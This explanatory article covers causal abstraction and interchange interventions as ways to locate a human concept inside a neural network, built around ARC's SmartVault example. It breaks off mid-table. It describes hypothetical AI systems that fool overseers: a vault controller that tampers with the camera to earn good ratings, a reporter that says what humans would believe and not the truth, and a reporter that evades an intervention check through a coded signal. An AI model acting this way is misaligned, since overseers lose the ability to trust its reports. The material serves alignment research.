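# Causal abstraction as a way to find a human concept inside an AI model

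## The vault problem and the proposal to search by causal role

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a short causal model, stated in terms that people use, correctly describes a much more detailed system. In AI research, the detailed system is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights adjusted during training. Roughly, the short model describes the network when changing a part of the network has the same effect as making the matching change to the short model. Researchers use this idea to test claims such as "this part of the network computes that quantity". They alter the part, let the rest of the network run, and check whether the output changes as it would if the claim were true.

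It is an open question whether causal abstraction can locate a particular human concept inside a network. The standard example of such a concept, the presence of a diamond in a room, comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

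### The vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not understand the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate some of the forecast videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast the second model rates highest.

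The weakness is that the ratings are based on the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond on its pedestal, earns the same rating as a plan that stops the thief. The actions are too complicated for people to follow, so nobody notices the difference from the plan itself. More cameras and more careful raters would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues think these precautions are sensible but do not want to rely on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans may get around any set of sensors, and because an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system is already in a bad position.

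Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts a normal-looking video after a plan that involves tampering. The video looks normal only because of the tampering, so some part of the predictor's computation must have taken it into account. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering, even though the forecast video shows no trace of it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in this sense, including facts as simple as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

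### Two reporters that fit the same answers

An obvious method is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is an extra output module that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about the room. It learns from answers that people supply. People can supply answers only for situations they understand, so the examples come from runs in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is crude enough for a person to see. The designers hope that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also get the hard ones right.

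To show how the hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities for inferring unknown values from known ones. The two nets need not have the same variables. A person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. Christiano and colleagues grant that real networks will be messier, but argue that a method should work in the clean case too.

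One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the person's. To report where the diamond is, it searches the points in space for the diamond and picks the option on the person's list that covers its location. Its answer is what the person should believe, given everything the predictor has inferred.

The other, the human simulator, takes only the earlier video, the action sequence and the forecast video from the predictor. It then reproduces the inference a person would draw from them and gives that as its answer.

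The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answer on every training example, because the examples contain only situations in which people judge correctly. They therefore have the same loss, the error score that training tries to reduce, and the examples give no reason to expect one over the other. If any of the human answers are wrong anyway, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes and the direct translator does not. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), a paper about training language models under varying strengths of oversight, uses the same pair to explain the problem it addresses.

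Better examples do not obviously favor the direct translator, because the simulator can improve along with the labels. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result, since the operator knows what the trick was. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a human operator could devise fits those labels as well as the direct translator does. They also consider having AI assistants extend human science before anyone labels the examples. People could then recognize more tricks, but a plan that exploits something beyond the extended science would still go unreported.

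### A causal model of the vault

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, a rule that sets the variable's value from the values of other variables. Inputs are the variables whose values come from outside the model. Causal models are also used in work on agency, harm and manipulation, and *Causality a brief introduction* presents them to AI safety readers for that purpose.

A very small causal model is enough to state the vault problem exactly. The one below was made for this reference and does not come from Christiano and colleagues. It has two inputs, theft *t* and tampering *k*, each 0 or 1, and three mechanisms:

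- *D* = 1 − *t* (the diamond is in the vault unless someone steals it);
- *C* = 1 if *D* = 1 or *k* = 1, and otherwise *C* = 0 (the camera shows a diamond if there is one, or if someone has tampered with the camera);
- *B* = *C* (a person watching the camera believes whatever it shows).

| Theft *t* | Tampering *k* | Diamond *D* | Camera *C* | Belief *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
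| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last mechanism is close to how a careful reasoner would think if they saw only the screen, though it may seem unkind to the person, who understands what camera tampering is. If theft and tampering happen independently, each in one run out of ten, then the diamond is in the vault in about 99 of every 100 runs where the screen shows it (0.9 divided by 0.91).

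Truth and belief differ only in the bottom row, the concealed theft. Suppose people can label the other three rows correctly and the concealed theft never appears among the examples. Exactly two yes-or-no rules that depend on *t* and *k* fit those three rows, because only the answer in the bottom row is left open. One is *D*, the direct translator's answer, and the other is *C*, which equals *B* and is the human simulator's answer.

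An intervention can separate variables that the examples cannot. Intervening means setting a variable to a chosen value, regardless of the mechanism that normally determines it, and letting everything downstream follow. In the run with no theft and no tampering, setting *D* to 0 makes the camera show an empty pedestal (*C* = 0), but *t* remains 0 because theft lies upstream of the diamond. Someone who only observed *D* = 0, without setting it, would conclude that *t* = 1. Setting *C* to 0 in the same run instead makes the person believe that the diamond has gone, while *D* stays at 1.

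Here, "causal role" means the pattern of such responses. The diamond responds to theft but not to tampering, and it affects the camera image only when there is no tampering. The camera image responds to both theft and tampering, and the person's belief depends on that image.

The imagined predictor for this vault has three internal units, each of which stores a number while the predictor computes. The first, *h*₁ = 1 − *t*, tracks whether the diamond is in the vault, so this reference calls it a diamond variable. The second, *h*₂ = *k*, carries the tampering value forward. The third, *h*₃, is 1 if *h*₁ = 1 or *h*₂ = 1 and 0 otherwise, and its value is the forecast of what the camera will show. This reference calls *h*₃ a human-belief variable because its value tracks what a person watching the camera would conclude.

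An experimenter who did not know the wiring could tell *h*₁ and *h*₃ apart by setting each to 0 in a run with tampering and no theft, where both equal 1. The human causal model predicts that if the diamond vanished in this run, the camera would still show a diamond. When she sets *h*₁ to 0, the forecast stays at 1, as predicted. When she restores *h*₁ and sets *h*₃ to 0, the forecast drops to 0, so *h*₃ does not behave as the diamond should.

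### From answers to causal roles

Parts of this idea are already in the 2021 report. Christiano and colleagues say that when a person on camera looks safe, they care about the causal history behind the image. In their example, someone swaps your chair for an identical one while you are not looking. It would be wrong to explain the chair's unchanged appearance by saying that it is the same chair and nothing happened to it. Their informal criteria for when a model "knows" a fact are also partly causal. They look for a feature of the computation that robustly correlates with the fact, where that correlation is responsible for the model's good performance. They do not claim that these criteria amount to a definition.

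In an appendix on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, Christiano and colleagues write that in a very simple case, researchers might find a single neuron that represents whether there is a diamond in the room, and read it. They note that the neuron might instead represent "human thinks there is a diamond", and suggest that researchers might be able to rule this out by examining its relationships to other neurons. They expect the hard cases to be those in which a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals.

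Causal order alone is too weak to tell the direct translator from the human simulator. The direct translator reads results that the predictor computes on the way to its forecast, whereas the human simulator needs the forecast itself, so Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters that depend on late stages of the computation. Their counterexample is a robber who rigs the camera before stealing the diamond. Once the rigging has worked, it is settled that nobody will believe a theft happened, but the theft itself is still undecided. The vault model has the same shortcut. A reporter that answers "yes" whenever *h*₂ is 1 can ignore *h*₁. It reads only early units and still gives the human simulator's answer in every row.

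Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using interventions on the predictor to test the reporter. He entered the idea in a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran in January and February 2022, which received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. His was the only prize-winning entry in a category that ARC's *ELK prize results* described as using the reporter to define causal interventions on the predictor. The procedure takes a case and a supposition, such as "what if the answer to this question had been no?". It finds the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give that answer, recomputes everything downstream, and puts other questions to the reporter. A person then judges whether the new answers are consistent with one another. If the supposition is that the diamond is gone, answers about the rest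 of the scene should change as they would if the diamond were missing.

ARC objected that the procedure works best when each answer depends on a small, fixed set of the predictor's variables, and such a set may not exist. For example, a predictor might keep a running list of claims in some internal language, and where it stored a given claim would depend on what else it had recorded and in what order.

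The other objection involves a more devious reporter, which could monitor one fixed spot in the predictor. While the spot looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. When the spot has changed, the reporter reads the change as a coded description of the supposition and simulates a human who has heard it. Altering that spot takes a smaller change than really removing the diamond from the predictor's state, so the procedure picks the smaller change, and all the follow-up answers are consistent.

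The coded message works because the reporter both helps to select the intervention and answers the questions that grade it. An experimenter can remove the reporter by searching the predictor's parts and grading each one by how intervening on it affects the predictor's forecast, as in the test of *h*₁ and *h*₃. A mark that the later units do not use then has no effect on the grade, because it cannot change the forecast.

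### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the proposal to find the diamond by its causal role runs as follows.

1. People have a causal model that contains the diamond.
2. The predictor contains something that plays the same role in its computation.
3. Tests by intervention can show which part of the predictor plays that role.
4. Only one part passes the tests, up to harmless re-coding.

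If all four hold, the part that passes is the diamond variable, and the owner can read it to learn whether the diamond is in the vault, even after a concealed theft.

The human causal model has to come first because it defines what to look for. Theft removes the diamond, a working camera shows the diamond if it is there, and tampering can produce the picture without it. Together these statements describe a role that part of a network could fill. Without them, the experimenter has only labelled videos, which do not distinguish the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues make this premise easier to accept by considering only concepts that people already have, and only clear cases. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case of robbery. Replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is not, and they do not require a method to classify it. The human model must also be right about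 how the diamond connects to theft and to the camera, which it might not be.

A search for the part that plays the role can succeed only if such a part exists, and accurate forecasts do not guarantee that it does. A different predictor for the same vault could have a single hidden unit that computes *t* × (1 − *k*) and a forecast of 1 minus that unit. The hidden unit equals 1 only for an unconcealed theft, so this predictor forecasts the camera perfectly in all four rows, yet no hidden unit holds *D*. One can still recover *D* here from the input *t*, but the SmartVault's inputs are video and long sequences of actuator commands, none of which directly records whether a theft occurred. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a post about the contest, gives a reason for optimism, which is that the predictor's net and the human's both reflect the same underlying reality, so some way of mapping between them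 exists. But in a footnote to the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues say they have no precise way to specify what the translating functions should do, or even why one should expect them to exist.

Interventions are needed because *h*₁ and *h*₃ have identical values on the rows that people can label, so observing more of those rows cannot separate them. An experimenter who sets the units herself can produce a combination that the labelled runs lack, in this case a missing diamond and a rigged camera. She needs a run in which she knows that the camera is rigged and the diamond is in place, a way to overwrite part of the network, and the human causal model to predict what the camera should then show. She does not need to stage a concealed theft or find someone who can recognise one. Researchers usually take the new value from the network's run on another input, which is called an interchange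 intervention. The third premise is that such tests can distinguish a part that plays the diamond's role from a part that only agrees with the diamond on familiar cases.

The phrase "*the* diamond variable" makes sense only if the variable is unique, apart from how its values are coded. A predictor could store 0 for a diamond in the vault and 1 for a missing one, or 7 and 3, and a single run in which people can plainly see the diamond would show which number means "present". This re-coding is harmless because it doesn't change which situations share a value. A harmful change regroups the situations, so that a concealed theft shares a value with the cases where the diamond is safe. *Prizes for ELK proposals* raises the same problem for reporters, because a search for just any mapping from the AI's model to the human's may return the human simulator. If *h*₁ and a part that equals 1 during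 a concealed theft both passed every test, the experimenter would have two readings that agree in the top three rows of the table and disagree in the bottom one.

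## When one causal model is an abstraction of another

Finding the diamond by its causal role means comparing two models that share no variables. The person's model of the vault has a few named variables, while a real predictor has a huge number of unnamed ones. The comparison requires a rule for translating from one model to the other and a standard for rejecting bad translations. The same problem arises outside neural networks, since scientists often describe one system at several levels of detail.

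### Exact transformation

A translation that looks sensible can fail if it combines variables with different effects. Doctors once treated total blood cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease, but trials that used diet to change it reached opposite conclusions. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) attribute the conflict to using total cholesterol as a variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and according to the consensus they cite, LDL harms the heart while HDL protects it. One diet can raise the total through LDL and another through HDL, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect, and no causal model that keeps only the total can be right.

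Their definition of a good translation uses two maps. The state map, τ, takes a complete setting of the low-level variables and returns a complete setting of the high-level ones. The intervention map, ω, takes an intervention on the low-level model and returns one on the high-level model. Write Run(*M*) for the values that all the variables of a model *M* take once it has run. Then the high-level model *H* is an exact transformation of the low-level model *L* if, for every low-level intervention *i* that ω covers,

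τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*)).

On the left, we intervene on the detailed system, let it run, and translate the outcome. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the short model, and let that run. Both must give the same values for all the high-level variables. Rubenstein and colleagues allow for chance, so their two sides are probability distributions. The version above, without chance, comes from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). It suits a network that always computes the same output from the same input.

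In the vault example, the state map determines theft (*D*) from *h*₁ and tampering (*C*) from *h*₃, the predictor's two inputs, and ignores *h*₂. The earlier test of *h*₁ was one instance of the equation, because both sides give a missing diamond and a normal picture.

One of the two conditions on the intervention map is that every high-level intervention must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention. Otherwise the high-level model would include interventions that nobody could carry out in the low-level model.

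The map must also respect order, meaning that if one intervention includes another, its translation includes the other's translation. In an example from Rubenstein and colleagues, *X*₁ is always 1, *X*₂ varies at random, and the high-level model keeps only their sum. Setting *X*₂ to 0 fixes the sum at 1, so the obvious translation is "set the sum to 1". Setting both to 0 becomes "set the sum to 0". The high-level model's predictions are all correct, but the map doesn't respect order. At the low level, a person can set *X*₂ to 0 and then also set *X*₁ to 0, but in the high-level model the second step contradicts the first.

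Whether a transformation is exact depends on which interventions it has to cover. The same paper describes a linear system in which many small causes act on many small effects. The average cause and the average effect form an exact transformation of this system if each small cause has the same total influence on the effects and experimenters always set all the causes at once or all the effects at once. LDL and HDL do not meet the first condition. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their examples would no longer be exact with larger sets of interventions.

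### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformation accepts pairs of models that nobody would take for two descriptions of one system. Their simplest example works for any two models. The only intervention allowed on either model is the empty one, which changes nothing, and all the probability is on a single input to each. The state map sends every state of one model to the only state that the other ever reaches. The equation then holds, and a map built the same way works in the other direction. To rule this out, Beckers and Halpern require the match to hold for every probability distribution over the low-level inputs. For models without chance, each low-level input must then have a high-level partner for which the two routes agree.

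Another loophole comes from choosing the intervention map freely. Take two models with yes-or-no variables *X*₁ and *X*₂, one in which *X*₂ copies *X*₁ and one in which the two are independent. Suppose the only intervention allowed on the copying model sets *X*₁, and the only one allowed on the independent model sets both variables to the same value. If the map pairs "set *X*₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", and likewise for 0, each model is a transformation of the other, although only one of them has a causal link. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a related example where a high-level model has lost the causal link between two of its variables and is still an exact transformation of the low-level one.

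Beckers and Halpern respond by deriving the intervention map from the state map. An intervention fixes some variables and leaves a set of states possible. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one when the state map takes the states possible under the first exactly onto those possible under the second. In their election example, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and the high-level model keeps only the number of yes votes in each group. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting that group's total. Fixing a single vote as yes leaves every total from 1 to 33 possible. No high-level intervention does that, so this one has no counterpart and the definition doesn't cover it.

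The repaired definition, called abstraction, also requires every high-level state to be the translation of some low-level state. Without this, a high-level model could contain an extra variable that is always 1, together with arbitrary rules for what would happen if it were 0. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which deals with imperfect matches, starts from this definition because exact transformation is "arguably too flexible".

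A still stricter version, strong abstraction, drops the list of allowed interventions. Every high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart, and every low-level intervention that has a counterpart must satisfy the equation. Some good descriptions fail this test. An object near the ground has a mass, a velocity and a height, and a high-level model might keep only its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass doesn't determine either energy, because velocity and height could still be anything, so the rule pairs this intervention with doing nothing. But changing the mass of an object with a given velocity and height does change its energies, so the equation fails. The description works if the only allowed interventions set all three quantities together.

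Overlap between high-level variables causes a different failure. Suppose one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half of an image and another counts those in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the image, so the two counts can't be set independently.

### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction excludes this kind of overlap. It sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group of variables that the high-level model leaves out. Each high-level variable has its own map, which computes its value from its group alone. *H* is a constructive abstraction of *L* if the state map formed by combining these maps satisfies the equation.

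Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most useful notion in practice. They conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive.

In the vault example, constructive abstraction gives "the predictor contains a diamond variable" a precise meaning. It means that some group of units corresponds to *D*, and a map takes the values of those units to 0 or 1. In the imagined predictor, that group is just *h*₁. The unit *h*₃ can stand for either what the camera shows or what the person believes, but not both, so the human model matches this predictor only if *B* is left out.

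The definitions differ in how they treat leftover variables. Under strong abstraction, setting a leftover variable on its own corresponds to doing nothing in the high-level model, so it must not change anything that model describes. The vault predictor fails this test because setting *h*₂ to 0 during a concealed theft changes the forecast from 1 to 0. Geiger, Harding and Icard count only interventions on whole groups and let the leftover variables compute as usual. This is more practical for neural networks, where most of the computation lies between the quantities that anyone wants to name.

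*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) breaks the move from the low-level model to the high-level one into three steps. One drops the leftover variables and directly connects the variables they linked. Another merges each remaining group into a single variable, whose value is the list of its members' values. The last treats several of these lists as the same high-level value.

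Merging a variable's values can discard information that the high-level model needs. In one example, *Y* equals *X* + 2, and *X* is either 0 or 1. If both values of *X* are merged into "true", the high-level model no longer determines whether *Y* is 2 or 3.

Lorenz and Tull (2026) say in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that there is no agreement on which definition to use in which situation. They show that exact transformation, constructive abstraction and several other notions are cases of one consistency equation, the same comparison of two routes. They also propose a stronger form of constructive abstraction, in which each high-level mechanism must individually match a part of the low-level model.

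### A network that compares two pairs

A task from research on animal and child cognition is a small enough example to check by hand. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and no otherwise. An obvious way to do this is to decide whether each pair matches and then compare the two judgments.

Geiger, Harding and Icard write this as a circuit with four inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄, each 0 or 1. *S*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂ and 0 otherwise. *S*₂ is computed the same way from *A*₃ and *A*₄, and the result *R* is computed the same way from *S*₁ and *S*₂.

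The low-level model is a network of thirteen variables: four inputs *x*, two layers of four hidden units, *u* and *v*, and one output *y*. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights and replaces negative results with 0, an operation called ReLU. The rows of each matrix correspond to the sending units and the columns to the receiving units.

```
W1 =  1 -1  0  0      W2 =  1 -1  1  0      W3 =  1
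     -1  1  0  0            1 -1  1  0            1
      0  0  1 -1           -1  1  0  1           -0.99
      0  0 -1  1           -1  1  0  1           -0.99
```

The paper omits the minus signs on the last two weights. Without them, the network gives the wrong answer when both pairs differ. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues include the minus signs in their formula for a larger version of the network.

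Multiplied out, the weights are easy to follow:

- *u*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *u*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), and likewise *u*₃ and *u*₄ for *x*₃ and *x*₄;
- *p* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ is then 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it does not, and *q* = *u*₃ + *u*₄ does the same for the other pair;
- *v*₁ = ReLU(*p* − *q*), *v*₂ = ReLU(*q* − *p*), *v*₃ = *p* and *v*₄ = *q*;
- *y* = ReLU(*v*₁ + *v*₂ − 0.99*v*₃ − 0.99*v*₄), which is ReLU(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)).

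We can match the network with the circuit by assigning each input to its counterpart, the group {*u*₁, *u*₂} to *S*₁, {*u*₃, *u*₄} to *S*₂, and *y* to *R*. *S*₁ is 1 if *u*₁ = *u*₂, *S*₂ is 1 if *u*₃ = *u*₄, and *R* is 1 if *y* is 0 or less. The *v* layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

When the network runs on the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first layer gives *u* = (1, 0, 0, 0), the next gives *v* = (1, 0, 1, 0), and *y* = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so *R* = 0. The circuit also gives 0, since the first pair differs and the second matches.

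Next, we intervene on both models. In the circuit, we set *S*₂ to 0, as if the other pair differed too. *S*₁ is already 0, so *R* becomes 1. In the network, we set *u*₃ and *u*₄ to 1 and 0, the values they take when *x*₃ = 1 and *x*₄ = 0. This gives *p* = *q* = 1, *v* = (0, 0, 1, 1), and *y* = ReLU(−1.98) = 0, which translates to *R* = 1. The inputs are unchanged in both models and *S*₁ = *S*₂ = 0 in both, so translating the network's state after its intervention gives the circuit's state after its own.

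The hidden units affect the output only through *p* and *q*, so four cases cover every combination of hidden values that the network can reach:

| *p* | *q* | *y* | *S*₁ | *S*₂ | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The qualification about reachable values matters because the match between the models can fail outside them. No input makes *u*₁ and *u*₂ both equal to 5, but an experimenter could force them to. They would still be equal, so a map that covered all numbers would translate them as "same". If the other pair matches, the circuit then predicts *R* = 1, but *p* is now 10, *y* is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and *R* comes out as 0. Geiger and his co-authors avoid this by leaving the maps undefined for values that never occur, whereas Beckers and Halpern require a map that covers all values.

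Merging values worked here because the later layers treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) alike. That condition fails in the example Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use to illustrate their three steps, a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. The network adds ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) and *x*₁ + *x*₂, and halves the total. They merge the first two units into one yes-or-no variable, "*x*₁ is at least as large", and end with a short model that returns *x*₁ if the variable is 1 and *x*₂ if it is 0. The short model gives the right output for every input. But if the input is (1, 2) and the two merged units are set to (3, 0), their values on the input (4, 1), the network returns (3 + 0 + 3)/2 = 3, while the short model, with its variable set to 1, returns 1. They present the short model as a constructive abstraction, but it doesn't meet their own definition, because the network uses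 the size of the difference and the merged variable keeps only the sign.

### Re-coding the activations first

The sameness network has hand-chosen weights that give each judgment its own units. A trained network usually spreads each quantity over many units, and each unit carries parts of several quantities. Constructive abstraction requires a separate group of units for each quantity, so it can miss a quantity that the network represents.

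A small example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues shows the difficulty. A network takes two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and outputs 1 if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the bits after a rotation by 20 degrees, so that each unit is a mixture of both:

- *Y*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ + 0.34*x*₂
- *Y*₂ = −0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

On the input (1, 1), the units hold about 1.28 and 0.60. Suppose an experimenter tries to change only the first bit to 0 by setting *Y*₁ to 0.34, its value on the input (0, 1). Rotating the hidden layer back then gives bits of about 0.12 and 0.68 instead of the intended 0 and 1.

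An alignment map deals with this by re-coding the activations before they are grouped. The map must be invertible, so that it loses no information, and it can be as simple as a rotation. Applying a map α to a network *L* gives a new model, α(*L*), whose variables are the re-coded activations. Each mechanism of α(*L*) undoes the re-coding, applies the network's own mechanisms, and re-codes the result. In the example, rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives two variables that equal the two bits, and she can set either one without changing the other.

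Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that α(*L*) is always an exact transformation of *L*. To set a re-coded variable, the experimenter computes the layer as usual, re-codes it, overwrites that variable's value, and converts the result back to activations.

The resulting definition also specifies a class of permitted alignment maps. *H* is an abstraction of *L* relative to that class if *H* is a constructive abstraction of α(*L*) for some α in the class. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this abstraction-under-translation and propose it as an account of what it means for any system, brain or machine, to implement a computation.

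They report that, in a network trained on the sameness task, researchers could not match the circuit to groups of units, but could match it after rotating a hidden layer. Most work on language models likewise permits only linear maps, partly because later parts of a network can easily read information stored in linear form. This restriction is a working assumption and has exceptions. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols in a form that no linear map separates, although Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Some restriction on the maps is necessary because without one, under mild conditions, every network implements every algorithm.

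### A circuit that stores the answer

A different circuit for the same task, also from Geiger, Harding and Icard, shows how far an alignment map can stretch the idea of intervening on a variable. It has the same four inputs and the same result, but its two middle variables differ:

- *E*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, just like *S*₁;
- *E*₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs;
- *R* copies *E*₂.

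No variable in this model records whether the second pair matches, but the pair matches exactly when *E*₁ and *E*₂ are equal. An alignment map can therefore keep *E*₁ as *S*₁, replace *E*₂ with *S*₂ (1 if *E*₁ = *E*₂, 0 otherwise), and leave the other variables unchanged. The map is invertible, and the re-coded model is exactly the original circuit.

Take the input 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs match and the answer is 1. In the original circuit, setting *S*₁ to 0 changes the answer to 0. In the answer-storing circuit, *E*₁ holds the right information, but setting it to 0 leaves the answer at 1, because *R* depends only on *E*₂, and *E*₂ doesn't depend on *E*₁.

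The matching intervention has to rewire the circuit. It fixes *E*₁ at 0 and also gives *E*₂ a new mechanism, "1 if *A*₃ and *A*₄ differ", which reads only two of the inputs. On 1, 1, 0, 0 the new *E*₂ is 0, and so is *R*, as the original circuit predicts. To set *S*₁ to 1, the experimenter fixes *E*₁ at 1 and makes *E*₂ equal to "1 if *A*₃ and *A*₄ match". (The paper gives this second rewiring as the one for setting *S*₁ to 0.)

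A vault predictor could be built the same way, with one unit that correctly tracks the diamond but isn't used to compute the forecast. Overwriting that unit would not change the forecast. An experimenter could still define operations that change the forecast as if the diamond were gone, but these operations would replace parts of the predictor's computation.

### Interventions that stay modular

Replacing mechanisms in this way goes beyond setting a variable to a value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the word interventional for any operation that takes a model's mechanisms and returns new ones. Taken together, these operations are far too many to be useful, because some of them rewrite the entire model. The definition of exact transformation therefore admits only collections of operations that behave like ordinary settings of variables. Such a collection is called an intervention algebra,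 and it obeys two rules:

- operations on different variables give the same result in either order;
- when two operations target the same variable, only the later one counts.

Setting the digits of a number obeys both rules. For example, setting the tens digit of 472 to 5 and the units digit to 9 gives 459 in either order, and setting the tens digit to 5 and then to 1 gives 412, the same as setting it to 1 alone. So the digits act like separate variables, even though the model stores a single number. Flipping a yes-or-no value breaks the second rule, because flipping it twice restores the original value instead of having the same effect as the second flip alone.

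The rules constrain how the answer-storing circuit can be rewired. Suppose someone has already set *S*₂ to 1 by making *E*₂ follow *E*₁, and now sets *S*₁ to 0. If she replaced *E*₂'s mechanism with "1 if *A*₃ and *A*₄ differ", she would undo the earlier intervention. The operation must instead depend on *E*₂'s current mechanism, and in this case it fixes *E*₂ at 0. Setting *S*₁ first gives the same final circuit.

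Without modularity, an experimenter could not be sure that removing the diamond would leave the camera's rigging unchanged. Interventions given by alignment maps are always modular, however indirect they are, so the answer-storing circuit passes the modularity test.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this circuit implements the original one. They recognise that many people will feel otherwise, and they attribute this to how little the match explains, especially about how a system would treat new inputs. Under their definition, whether the circuit counts as an implementation depends on which maps are allowed. Matching variables by grouping alone fails, because neither *E*₁ nor *E*₂ determines *S*₂. If the allowed maps include the re-coding above, the match is exact.

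## Interchange interventions and the search for a variable in a network

The definitions of causal abstraction cover every intervention in some large set, too many to try on a trained network. Many would also be pointless because they force units to values that no input produces, like the two fives in the sameness network. Researchers avoid this with interchange interventions, often called activation patching, in which they copy part of the network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another.

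### Swapping a value between two runs

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The network always gives the right total, but it could get there in several ways. Suppose an experimenter thinks it adds the first two numbers, holds the partial sum in a hidden unit called L₃, and then adds the third. She can test this in five steps.

1. She runs the network on a base input, (1, 3, 5). It outputs 9.
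2. She runs it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and records the value of L₃.
3. She runs the base input again, overwrites L₃ with the recorded value, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. She makes the same swap in the high-level model. The partial sum on the source is 4 + 5 = 9, so the total on the base becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
5. She compares the two outputs. The swap passes if the network also gives 14.

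If L₃ held only the first number, the network would output 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, and the swap would fail. But some pairs of inputs cannot reveal a wrong hypothesis. If the source is (1, 3, 9), the first two numbers are the same in both runs, so the output would still be 9 whether L₃ held the first number, the second, or their sum.

For this reason researchers repeat the test on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that pass. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it over all ordered pairs of inputs. For *n* inputs, a part *Z* of the network and a high-level variable *X*, it is

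(1/*n*²) × the number of pairs (*b*, *s*) for which Net(*b*, with *Z* from *s*) = High(*b*, with *X* from *s*).

Here *b* is the base, *s* is the source, and a translation puts the network's output into the high-level model's terms. If the experimenter swaps two variables at once, each from its own source, there are *n*³ combinations. Real tasks have far too many inputs to test every combination, so researchers score a sample. The score compares only the final outputs, whereas the equation for exact transformation compares the values of all the high-level variables.

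Probes, an older way to look for a quantity inside a network, are small separate models trained to predict the quantity from the network's activations. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) uses probes and similar tools to trace how a version of Llama 3 adds long numbers. It acknowledges this limit and leaves interventions to future work. The Stanford AI Lab post uses probes only to suggest where in a network to try a swap.

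### All sixteen swaps in the vault

The vault model has four possible inputs, one for each combination of theft *t* and tampering *k*, so there are 16 ordered pairs of base and source. The experimenter compares two units of the imagined predictor, *h*₁ (which holds *D*) and *h*₃ (which holds the camera image *C*), as candidates for the diamond variable.

For every pair, the human model takes the diamond from the source, keeps the tampering from the base, and computes what the camera shows. Swapping *h*₁ has the same effect, because the predictor then computes its forecast from the source's *h*₁ and the base's *h*₂. So *h*₁ passes on all 16 pairs.

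Swapping *h*₃ replaces the forecast itself with the source's forecast. Each cell in the table gives the human model's prediction, followed by the predictor's forecast after the swap.

| Base (*t*, *k*) | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
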